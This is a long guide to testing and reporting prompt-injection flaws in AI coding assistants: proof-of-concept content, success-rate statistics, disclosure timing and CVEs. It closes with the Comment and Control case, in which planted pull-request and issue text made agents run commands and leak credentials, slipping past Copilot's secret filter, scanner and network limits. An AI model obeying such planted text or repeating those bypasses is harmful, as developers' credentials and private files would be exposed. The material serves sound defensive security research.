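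This evidence is from 2024 and doesn't show how common suspensions are. It comes partly from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, which skews the sample, as acknowledged in the paper. Still, Microsoft warns that breaking its testing rules or service terms can lead to suspension, and it reserves the right to respond to activity that appears malicious "regardless of intent".

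Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research. The threat may also change what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder subjects and might avoid subjects such as tool use. If so, the threat deters people from studying tool use, where a coding assistant can do the most damage.

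If vendors protect researchers' accounts, an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and Longpre and colleagues admit that telling the two apart is the main difficulty. They suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that vendors could offer a transparent appeal and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. Until a vendor does something like this, a tester should avoid using an account that their job depends on. But they shouldn't open a new account to get around a ban, because Microsoft prohibits that.

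### When the model's safeguards block the work

Testers often use an AI model to help analyse a suspected flaw, but the model's misuse filters may block this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some of these filters for people whose identity and work the company has checked. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic split the programme into three levels of access.

Individual bug bounty hunters can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access, which covers confirming and triaging vulnerabilities. Applicants need a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. They also have to describe their security work and, in most cases, let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

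Exploit development and authorised penetration testing require the next level, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. An independent tester may therefore get help confirming that a flaw exists but be refused help writing a working exploit. Anthropic also warns that its filters sometimes block work that a participant's level allows.

Verification doesn't replace permission to test a product, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. If a tester reproduces an attack on Claude Code from a verified account with relaxed filters, a triager may ask whether an ordinary user's filters would have stopped it. The tester should repeat the attack from an ordinary account and report which account produced each result. Testers may not need verification at all, because they can often demonstrate a missing approval with a harmless command.

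### What a proof of concept contains

A triager needs enough information to recreate the test without guessing. The following details are worth recording during testing because some are hard to recover later.

| Detail | Why the triager needs it |
|---|---|
| Product and harness version | To check whether a later version has already fixed the flaw |
| Model name, as precisely as the product shows it | Another model may respond differently to the same text |
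| Date, time and time zone | The vendor can change a hosted model without changing the harness; staff can also search their logs for that time |
| Operating system | Sandboxes and command shells differ between systems |
| Settings and permission mode | These determine whether the product should have asked for approval |
| A fresh test project | Old instructions or saved approvals could explain the result |
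| The attacker's starting access | The attack may be trivial if the attacker already controls the victim's machine |
| Exact steps, including the injected text and everything the victim does | To repeat the test and assess how much user interaction it needs |
| Expected and observed behaviour | To see which part of the result the tester considers wrong |
| Logs or a conversation ID | To confirm which tools ran and in what order |
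| The security boundary crossed | To distinguish a vulnerability from unwanted output |
| A control run without the injected text | To check that the text caused the effect |

Recording the wrong permission mode can invalidate the whole report. For example, a tester may think that a command bypassed Claude Code's approval prompt when the session was actually in Auto mode. A saved approval can cause the same mistake, because a command the tester once chose to always allow may run months later without a prompt. Assistants can store these approvals outside the project, so they may still apply in a new folder. A new user account or virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) is safer. Microsoft asks for steps that reproduce the issue on a fresh install.

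The expected behaviour should come from something the vendor published, such as a documentation page or the wording of a prompt. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft asked Microsoft 365 Copilot testers to explain how they expected the system to behave. This explanation is useful for any assistant, because a tester who can't give one may not have found a boundary.

Microsoft wants the conversation ID in Copilot reports, and testers can get it by typing "/id" into the chat. For an assistant that runs on the tester's machine, the equivalent may be a session log. These logs can contain file contents and keys, which is another reason to test in a project with nothing private in it.

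The control run should change only one thing. If the test uses an issue with planted text, the control should remove that text and keep the rest of the issue, the user's request and the settings the same. An empty issue would be a poor control, because the assistant would have a different task. It also helps to show that the safeguard missing from the attack run normally works. For example, the tester can openly ask the assistant to visit the same outside address and record that it requests confirmation. This rules out the possibility that the tester had turned confirmations off. The tester should repeat both the attack and the control and report every result.

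### Proving harm without causing any

A tester can prove that an assistant would leak a secret without risking a real one. They put a long random string in a test project file, name the file as if it were private, and check whether the string appears somewhere it shouldn't. Nobody could guess the string, so finding it there shows that the assistant sent the file's contents. Using a new string for each run lets the tester match each result to its run.

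The string should be worthless but shouldn't be labeled as fake. If the file is called "fake-secret-for-testing", the model may treat the string less carefully than it would a real password, and the triager could fairly object to the test. The string also shouldn't copy the exact format of a real company's keys, because an automated scanner might mistake it for a leaked credential and alert that company.

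To show that data left the machine, the tester should send it to a server they control that records the time and contents of each request. A server on the same computer is the safest option, but the harness may apply different rules to local addresses. If the vendor's promise concerns outside websites, the tester should use an outside address that belongs to them. A public request-logging service would be quicker to set up, but it would give the data and perhaps the attack to another company.

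A marker file is enough to demonstrate a flaw that runs commands. The planted text tells the assistant to run a command that creates an empty file with an unusual name, and the tester checks whether the file exists. The Check Point researchers opened a calculator instead, which makes a clear video. A marker file also works on a CI machine without a screen, and it records when the command ran. If the flaw lets an assistant write outside the project, the tester can put the marker in an otherwise empty folder next to the project.

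These methods don't rely on the assistant's own account of what it did, since a model can't add an entry to the tester's server log without making a request.

The location of the planted text also matters, because anyone can see an issue in a public project and other people's assistants may read it. A private test project avoids this, but the tester may have to invite the second account that plays the attacker, which gives it more access than a stranger would have. The tester should give that account as little access as possible and mention the extra access in the report.

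### A complete report

The following report describes an invented flaw in an invented assistant, Larkspur. It uses a placeholder for the injected text, but a real report would include that text in full because the triager can't repeat the test without it.

> **Larkspur sends a private file to an outside site without asking for confirmation**
>
> **Summary.** A person who can open an issue in a project can make Larkspur send them a file from a developer's copy of that project. According to its documentation, Larkspur shows a confirmation prompt before it contacts any new site, but its page-preview tool doesn't show one.
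>
> **Environment.** The tests used Larkspur 4.2.1, the latest version on 12 November 2026, with the October 2026 release of the Larkspur Large model. They ran on a new Ubuntu 24.04 virtual machine with default settings, "Ask" permission mode, no approved sites and no MCP servers.
>
> **Attacker's access.** The attacker has an account that can open issues, but can't change the project's files or reach the developer's machine.
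>
> **Steps to reproduce.**
>
> 1. Unpack the attached test project on a fresh installation. The file notes/private.txt contains a random string created for this test.
> 2. From a second account, open an issue that reports a spelling mistake and contains this text: [INJECTED TEXT REMOVED]
> 3. As the developer, open the project in Larkspur and accept the trust prompt.
> 4. Ask Larkspur to fix the issue. Approve nothing else.
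> 5. Check the test server's log.
>
> **Expected behaviour.** Larkspur asks for confirmation before it contacts the server, as described on the "Network access" page of its documentation.
>
> **Observed behaviour.** The server received a request containing the random string in 14 of 20 runs. Larkspur showed no confirmation prompt in any run.
>
> **Controls.** With the injected text removed from the issue, the server received no requests in 20 runs. When the developer asked Larkspur to open the same address with its ordinary web tool, Larkspur asked for confirmation every time.
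>
> **Impact.** An outsider can obtain the contents of a private project file when a developer asks Larkspur to work on the outsider's issue. The reporter didn't test files outside the project.
>
> **Evidence.** Session logs and matching server logs cover all 40 runs, and a screen recording shows one successful run.
>
> **Suggested fix.** Make the page-preview tool use the same confirmation check as the ordinary web tool.
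>
> **Data and tools.** The reporter owns both accounts and the server, and accessed nobody else's data. An AI tool helped to edit this report, but the reporter ran every step and checked every log personally.

The second control is especially useful because it shows that Larkspur's confirmation works for one tool and fails for another, which gives an engineer something specific to correct. The statement about files outside the project may make a triager more inclined to trust the reporter's other claims, because it shows that the reporter hasn't exaggerated this one.

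Vendors ask for slightly different additional details. Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the vulnerability and any plans to publish it, while Microsoft asks for the name of the bounty programme.

### A version that triage would reject

Another finder might discover the same flaw and send this:

> Larkspur has a critical indirect prompt injection vulnerability, with a severity score of 10.0. An attacker could hide instructions in an issue and steal all of a company's secrets, which could lead to remote code execution and complete takeover of the company's infrastructure. To reproduce the attack, a tester puts a malicious prompt in an issue and asks Larkspur to read it, and Larkspur will leak the data. The proof is Larkspur's reply, "I have sent the file." The working prompt is available once the bounty has been agreed.

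The flaw is real, but a triager would be right to reject this report. It gives no version, settings or injected text, so nobody can repeat the test. The only evidence is the model's own statement, which may be false. Because the finder never mentions the missing confirmation, the report shows at most that planted text influenced the model. It gives no evidence for its claims about code execution and infrastructure.

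A finder who attaches conditions to disclosure could lose more than the bounty. Anthropic gives safe harbour only to people who disclose a flaw unconditionally. Microsoft forbids finders to demand a reward by threatening to withhold a vulnerability, and it may permanently exclude someone from its programme for a severe violation.

### Why GitHub wants impact and human validation

Triagers now receive many reports like the second one. In May 2026, GitHub wrote that submissions had grown significantly across the industry over the past year. It welcomed some of this growth but said there had been a sharp rise in reports with no proof of concept, attack scenarios that didn't hold up when examined, and findings it already lists as ineligible. Some programmes had shut down. GitHub gave no figures for its own programme and didn't say how many of the poor reports AI had written.

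More people are finding real flaws too. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), Microsoft paid 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before. A vendor that accepted fewer reports would miss some of these flaws.

GitHub now applies stricter criteria to reports. A finder has to show that an attacker can cross a security boundary, and GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without demonstrating that harm. The finder must also check the scope rules and validate any tool's output before submitting. GitHub will close a report in a known ineligible category as "Not Applicable", which may damage the finder's reputation score on HackerOne.

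GitHub uses AI in its own security work and welcomes AI-assisted findings that someone has reproduced and verified, but it holds the human researcher responsible for their accuracy. Microsoft has a similar rule and may suspend or remove people who submit large numbers of reports that no human has validated.

Human validation is especially important for flaws found through prompts, because an AI tool can write a convincing report about a test that never took place, complete with an invented log. Rereading the report won't reveal this, so someone has to run the steps on a clean machine and check the marker file or the server log themselves.

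GitHub also asks for short reports with a brief summary, clear steps with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. Long theoretical accounts and AI-generated filler slow triage because they make the finding harder to see. A finder can keep the main text short by putting logs and configuration files in attachments.

Testers can usually meet the demand for "real exploitation" while following rules that limit exploitation to the minimum, because sending a random string to their own server crosses the same boundary as stealing a password. This is harder when a flaw might expose data on a vendor's servers and the tester can't recreate the situation with two accounts of their own. The tester should then report what they have, explain which further step would prove the impact, and ask the vendor to perform or authorise it.

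Vendors treat such incomplete proof differently. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with the submission. Microsoft may pay part of a bounty for a report without a functioning exploit, and may increase the payment if the finder supplies one within 90 days. Under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, a complete report of a critical flaw earns $5,000 and an incomplete one earns $500.

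## Showing that a probabilistic flaw can be reproduced

An attack on an AI coding assistant can succeed in one session and fail in the next, even if the tester changes nothing. Google has said that when an attack doesn't work for the staff who check reports, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the effect occurs about once in a hundred tries. A finder can resolve much of this uncertainty by repeating the attack and reporting how often it worked.

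### Why the same input leads to different actions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. After reading a planted instruction, a model might give a 30% probability to a token that starts a tool call and 70% to one that starts a harmless reply, so some runs would start a tool call and others would not.

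Small differences between runs grow because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and produced different solutions.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation between runs at that setting. One cause is that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests as a batch, and that the batch can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, other customers' requests can therefore change which one the model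 produces.

Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests can have a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Differences in individual tokens may be rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of responses from OpenAI's API with a fixed random seed, which diverged at only a few token positions. But a single different token can change the outcome if it determines whether the assistant replies or calls a tool.

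How often an attack succeeds also depends on the context in which the assistant reads it. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) delivered each of three malicious texts, unchanged, in three ways. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the texts succeeded in 4 of 45 runs (8.9%) when the agent read them in a document, 16 of 45 (35.6%) when it read them in a log, and 42 of 45 (93.3%) when a service returned them as an error message.

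The user's request can also have a large effect. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, ran Codex on 20 real projects that contained planted code. The code stole a test secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. They ran each combination of project, attack and request once, so these figures are averages across projects and don't show how reliably any one attack repeats.

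Changes to a hosted model or its filters can also alter the result. Google warns that an issue may disappear and reappear as a model's tuning changes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI tells developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and its API returns a "system_fingerprint" field that helps them track changes. People who test a finished coding assistant may never see this field, so the time they record for each run matters more.

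### Runs, successes and independence

A run is one complete attempt, from a freshly prepared project to the assistant's final message or a time limit the tester chose beforehand. A success is a run in which the harmful effect occurs, judged by evidence the tester specified before starting. Fu and colleagues counted a key as stolen only if the exact test string reached their server. If the agent only described the theft or printed a command, the run was a failure.

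A looser definition of success can inflate the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent unchanged requests to a model several times. The success rate appeared to be 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but fell to 50% when another model evaluated the answers. A tester would make a similar mistake by counting every run in which a coding assistant seemed willing to follow the planted text as a success.

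Runs are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, so the tester has to restore the fresh test setup before every run. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) ran every attack 50 times, each time in a new container, an isolated copy of the test system. Even with a full reset, twenty runs in one hour may all depend on a model version that the vendor replaces the next day, so it helps to spread the runs over several days.

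Some runs fail for technical reasons, such as a timeout. *PACE* (2026) reports these failures separately and excludes a result from its main table if more than 5% of its runs failed this way. A tester who repeats such runs without reporting them could be discarding attacks that a filter had blocked.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

For agent hijacks, OpenAI's Safety bounty requires the behaviour to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't specify how many runs a finder must make. It also doesn't specify whether the 50% refers to those runs or to the attack's true success rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed over an unlimited number of runs.

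In a short test, an attack's observed success rate can differ a lot from its true rate. An attack with a true rate of 40% will succeed in at least 10 of 20 runs about 24% of the time. One with a true rate of 60% will succeed in fewer than 10 about 13% of the time.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For *x* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is:

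[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If testers calculated such intervals for many attacks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Automating Deception* (2025) recommends the method for success rates close to 0% or 100%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of 0% to 0% for 0 successes in 20 runs, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works.

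For 14 successes in 20 runs, the Wilson formula gives (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. For 15 in 20, it gives about 53% to 89%, so one more success lifts the whole interval above 50%. More runs at the same 70% success rate can also do this, as 35 successes in 50 runs gives 56% to 81%.

OpenAI doesn't ask for a confidence interval, so a finder with 14 successes in 20 attempts can fairly say that the attack met the threshold in testing. However, they can't be confident that its true success rate is above 50%.

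Published experiments often leave the same doubt about how reliably an attack works. Fu and colleagues usually ran each attack 15 times on each model. One attack, which trapped the agent in a loop of retries, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs against GPT-5.4-mini in a Python project, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 75% for its success rate. It succeeded in 5 of 15 runs in an equivalent Rust project, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

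Triagers may make only a few attempts to reproduce a flaw. A flaw with a 30% success rate will fail to appear in three attempts about 34% of the time, because 0.7³ = 0.343. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, and how many attempts a triager would need to be fairly sure of seeing the flaw.

| True success rate | Chance that three tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
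|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 8% | 78% | 36 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

### Is 50% the right threshold?

A vendor has a practical reason to set a threshold. Staff can check an attack that succeeds 50% of the time in five tries, but one that succeeds 8% of the time takes 36 tries, each in a fresh environment. A programme that receives many unfounded reports can't spend that much time on every one.

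However, a threshold chosen for this reason reflects the effort of checking a report, not the danger to users. OpenAI's rule would exclude an attack that works 8% of the time, but if 30 developers independently encountered that attack, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%.

tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on a personal blog, also uses an 8% attack to argue against 50% thresholds. It imagines an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and calculates 80,000 unauthorised transfers. This exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the attacker's text is present every time. The post's proposed alternative is more convincing. Finders would report the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and vendors would pay more for higher rates. A programme could then accept an 8% flaw without paying as much as it would for an 80% one.

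The 92% figure also depends on the exposures being independent. Suppose instead that the attack always works on 8% of machines, perhaps because they have a certain tool installed, and never works on the rest. Thirty developers picked at random would still have a 92% chance of including at least one victim. But a single developer who opened the project 30 times would have an 8% chance of being harmed, since every attempt on the same machine would have the same result.

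Exposures are also linked when one user is warned about planted code and has it removed before anyone else opens it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents gave such warnings in about 31% of the runs that set up a project.

Measurements suggest that success rates vary between tasks in this way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet into doing five harmful tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25.

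Bjarnason and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary programming. One agent solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. Retrying an attack against one well-protected target may therefore help an attacker less than the simple formula implies.

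A finder can sometimes make a low-rate flaw easy to verify by separating what the model does from what the harness does. In the invented Larkspur report, the assistant sent out the private file in 14 of 20 runs, and the confirmation was missing in all 14. A triager can openly ask Larkspur to open an outside address with its page-preview tool, and should see on the first try that no confirmation appears. The 20 runs are needed only to show that a stranger's text can trigger the faulty tool.

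This shortcut doesn't work when planted text makes an agent misuse access that the user has granted, because no check is missing. If the product is hosted, the finder can still supply conversation IDs, which may let staff find the successful runs in the vendor's logs.

### Retesting the best prompt

Testers often try many wordings before they find one that works well. The best result then overstates the true success rate because it is partly luck, a problem called selection bias.

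Suppose a tester writes 50 versions of an injected text, each with a true success rate of 20%, and runs each version five times. There is a 95% chance that at least one version will succeed three times or more. The tester could then report that version's success rate as 60%, which is above OpenAI's threshold, even though its true rate is 20%.

To avoid this, the tester should choose the text first, decide how many further runs to make, and report only those runs. They also have to complete all of them, because stopping once the rate looks good would bias the result again.

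In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition that collected about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed on the same model the second time. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models.

In the competition's coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including early drafts, so a vendor shouldn't use this figure to estimate how often a carefully chosen attack would work.

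A finder who claims that an attack works in other situations needs to test that separately. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using one set of user tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. A finder can likewise develop the attack text using one request, such as fixing a spelling mistake, and then measure how often it works on ordinary requests they haven't tried.

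### Checking a fix

The same arithmetic applies when a finder retests a flaw that the vendor says it has fixed. If the prompt originally triggered the flaw in 8% of runs, 20 clean runs in a row would occur 19% of the time without any fix, because 0.92²⁰ = 0.189. It takes 36 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Even after 36 clean runs, the vendor may have reduced the flaw without removing it. If the fix cut the success rate from 8% to 2%, all 36 runs would still be clean about 48% of the time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports attacks that never succeeded in 144 test cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to 2.6%.

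The finder should also test the attack on the old version on the same day, if that version is still available. If the attack now fails there too, the vendor may have changed the hosted model or a filter, and the attack's failure on the new version doesn't show that the new software fixed the flaw.

An attack's original text may also stop working while a reworded version succeeds. In Codex, one attack that Fu and colleagues tested failed in all 15 runs, but a reworded version with the same goal succeeded in 7 of 15. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar problem in browser agents. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on about 31% to 95%. Some of this increase may come just from making more attempts.

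How much retesting is needed depends on what the vendor changed. If the vendor added a missing confirmation step, the finder can trigger the tool with an ordinary request and check that the confirmation appears, and the wording of the attack matters much less. If the vendor only retrained the model or added a filter, the finder should try several new wordings of the attack and report the new success rate with its confidence interval.

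### A format for reporting the numbers

The finder of the Larkspur flaw could report the test results like this. The retest figures are also invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | One request to fix the issue on a freshly restored virtual machine, ending with Larkspur's final message or after 15 minutes |
| Success | The test server receives that run's random string, and Larkspur shows no confirmation prompt |
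| Result | 14 of 20 runs, or 70% (95% Wilson interval 48% to 85%) |
| Control without the injected text | 0 of 20 runs (0% to 16%) |
| Technical failures | None |
| Choice of text | Best of 12 drafts; the 20 runs began after the choice, and the finder set their number in advance |
| Dates | 12 to 14 November 2026, with the same Larkspur and model versions throughout |
| Limits of the test | One project, one user request and one operating system |
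| Retest after the fix | New version: 0 of 20 runs (0% to 16%), with a confirmation prompt whenever Larkspur tried to contact the server. Old version on the same day: 13 of 20 (43% to 82%) |

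## Coordinating disclosure with one or several vendors

In coordinated disclosure, a finder who has shown a vendor that a flaw is real agrees with the vendor on when to make it public. The finder also has to settle who else needs to know, how long to wait for a fix, who assigns a CVE and who warns the product's users. The finder needs a plan in case the vendor refuses the report or never replies.

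For an ordinary bug, the release of a fix mostly settles when the finder can publish. A flaw found through prompts may have no clear point at which it is fixed, because the vendor can restrict one tool and leave the model as easy to mislead as before. It is then unclear how long the finder should wait before publishing.

### Fixed deadlines

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder will publish the flaw even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common choice.

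The main argument for a deadline is that a vendor has little reason to hurry while the flaw is secret. Secrecy may not protect users for long either, since other people can find the same flaw. Google thanked researchers from two security companies in its April 2026 advisory about Gemini CLI (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026).

The main argument against disclosure deadlines is that attackers may learn about the flaw before users have a fix. A deadline can also push a vendor towards a quick, narrow repair, such as blocking only the command the finder demonstrated.

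Deadlines are harder to apply to prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. A finder who promised to wait for one might never publish. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep a flaw confidential only until there is "a solution or sufficient mitigation". The policy doesn't define "sufficient", so the finder should agree early with the vendor on which change will count. For the invented Larkspur flaw, it would be enough for the page-preview tool to require the user's confirmation before contacting a new site, even if the model could still follow injected instructions.

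When to publish also depends on whether users can protect themselves. A project's maintainers can stop an agent from running on strangers' pull requests as soon as they hear about a flaw, so early publication helps them. If users have no workaround except to stop using the product, the finder has a better reason to grant the vendor an extension.

### Anthropic as vendor and as finder

Anthropic receives reports of vulnerabilities in its own products and also uses Claude to find them in other people's software. It has very different disclosure rules for the two roles.

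In its bounty policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. But they must not reveal "the existence of or any details relating to" a vulnerability to third parties or the public until they "have received written confirmation from us". The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to study. Anthropic sets the timetable for disclosing these flaws. The new timetable applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and its previous policy, with a 90-day deadline, covers earlier disclosures.

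| Question | Reports to Anthropic's bounty | Flaws Claude finds in others' software, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| When can the public learn of the flaw? | After Anthropic confirms in writing | After 30 days if Critical or High, 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released if that is sooner |
| Can the vendor get more time? | No deadline to extend | Possibly 14 days on request, if it is making progress |
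| What if attackers are already using the flaw? | No separate rule | Target of 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| What if the vendor is silent? | Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but sets no rule for silence | After 15 days Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, then publishes when the deadline expires |
| Who decides disputes? | Anthropic decides whether a vulnerability exists | Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity |
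| What if other products are affected? | Finders may report similar flaws to other organisations | Anthropic aims to notify every affected maintainer before publishing |

The periods in the right-hand column are targets, and Anthropic reserves the right to change them. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

Suppose Anthropic reports a High-severity flaw on 1 February 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 16 February, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator. The deadline is 3 March, or 17 March with an extension. The old 90-day deadline would have fallen on 2 May.

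Anthropic therefore controls the timing in both roles. This is partly justified because people choose to join a bounty programme and get legal protection and perhaps money for following its rules. But a deadline protects users against slow or silent vendors, and Anthropic can be slow or silent too. A finder can reasonably ask, in the first report, that Anthropic accept the timetable it sets for others. Anthropic doesn't have to agree, but its answer will be on record.

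Short deadlines can be hard on the people who write the fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but many maintainers could still reach the deadline without a fix. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by including candidate patches where it can and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports.

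The bounty policy is also unclear about refused reports. It restricts what finders may say about "a discovered vulnerability", so if Anthropic decides that a report doesn't describe one, the finder can argue that the restriction has ended. Rehberger published his account of the Files API attack after his report was closed as out of scope, and Anthropic then reversed that decision. But Anthropic also decides whether a finder has followed the policy and qualifies for safe harbour, so the cautious course is to tell Anthropic the intended publication date and ask for written confirmation.

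### Who assigns the CVE

A finder normally asks the vendor for a CVE number first. OpenAI and Google Cloud are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and assign CVE numbers for their own products. GitHub has assigned them for flaws in Claude Code.

OpenAI generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add a layer of defence. A missing approval check in the Codex program on a developer's computer could therefore get a CVE, while the same flaw in a version that runs in OpenAI's cloud probably wouldn't. When OpenAI assigns a CVE, it often reserves the number early and shares it with the finder, who can then include it in their draft write-up.

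OpenAI's rule makes sense if a CVE is mainly a signal to update. Users can't update OpenAI's servers, and once OpenAI has repaired them, everyone has the fix. But if the flaw exposed a user's passwords or keys, the user still has to replace them and won't learn this from the repair. A finder who can't get a CVE for a hosted product should still ask the vendor to notify affected customers.

AI companies may soon assign CVE numbers for other people's software as well. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial for AI companies that find many flaws. A participant can't assign a number if the software's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, the participant must tell the supplier that it may choose a CNA. If no CNA has assigned a number and published the record after 72 hours, the participant can do so. Participants must also notify suppliers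 before any public disclosure and try to avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws, so the 72 hours shouldn't be read as a recommended disclosure deadline.

Under the pilot's rules, any public disclosure that meets the CVE Program's criteria should get a CVE number "regardless of severity level". This supports requests from independent finders, although the pilot doesn't let them assign CVEs themselves.

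### Comment and Control

Comment and Control is an attack on AI agents that work inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on a project. Security researcher Aonan Guan published it on 15 April 2026. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in pull requests and issues made three vendors' agents expose credentials. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the systems attackers use to direct hacked machines. In this attack, both the instructions and the stolen credentials travel through GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a separate system.

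Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied each pull request's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands on a machine where the job's credentials were available. Guan used a title to instruct Claude to run commands, and Claude ran them and posted the output as a security finding in a comment.

Guan's first report, in October 2025, showed only that a harmless command ran (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal access tokens or its API key, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (Critical).

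Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It added this warning to the tool's documentation, telling maintainers to use the tool only on trusted pull requests and to require approval before it runs on outsiders' work. The award equals the $100 that Anthropic's current bounty policy offers for reports that lead to a documentation change, but neither Guan nor Lyons gives that as the reason.

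Anthropic also blocked the command Guan had used to read the credentials. He objected that other commands could also read them, and that a review tool should be able to use only the few commands it needs. He says in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that the attack should still work in principle with different text, though he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix.

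Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues. They planted text imitating a trusted part of the prompt in an issue's title and comments, and Gemini posted its API key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. Neither Guan nor Lyons quotes an explanation from Google, which didn't respond to Lyons. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but left the agent with the same tools.

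GitHub's Copilot coding agent was better protected. GitHub filtered credentials out of the agent's shell, scanned its changes for secrets and restricted its network access, but Guan got past all three measures. The filter left credentials in other processes on the same machine, the scanner didn't recognise them in encoded form, and the network rules allowed traffic to GitHub. The agent put the credentials in a pull request that the attacker could read. The victim had to assign the issue to Copilot for the attack to work, but the malicious instructions were invisible on the issue's normal page.

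GitHub first closed the report. It said the behaviour was a known issue without significant security risk, and that it couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Guan replied with code from the product showing that GitHub had built the filter to keep credentials away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as an "architectural limitation" it had already identified, and said it was exploring further restrictions.

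Guan won the argument by showing that one of GitHub's own controls had failed. GitHub paid for the report but still called the flaw a known limitation, so the payment didn't mean it accepted his view of the problem.

### Awards without advisories

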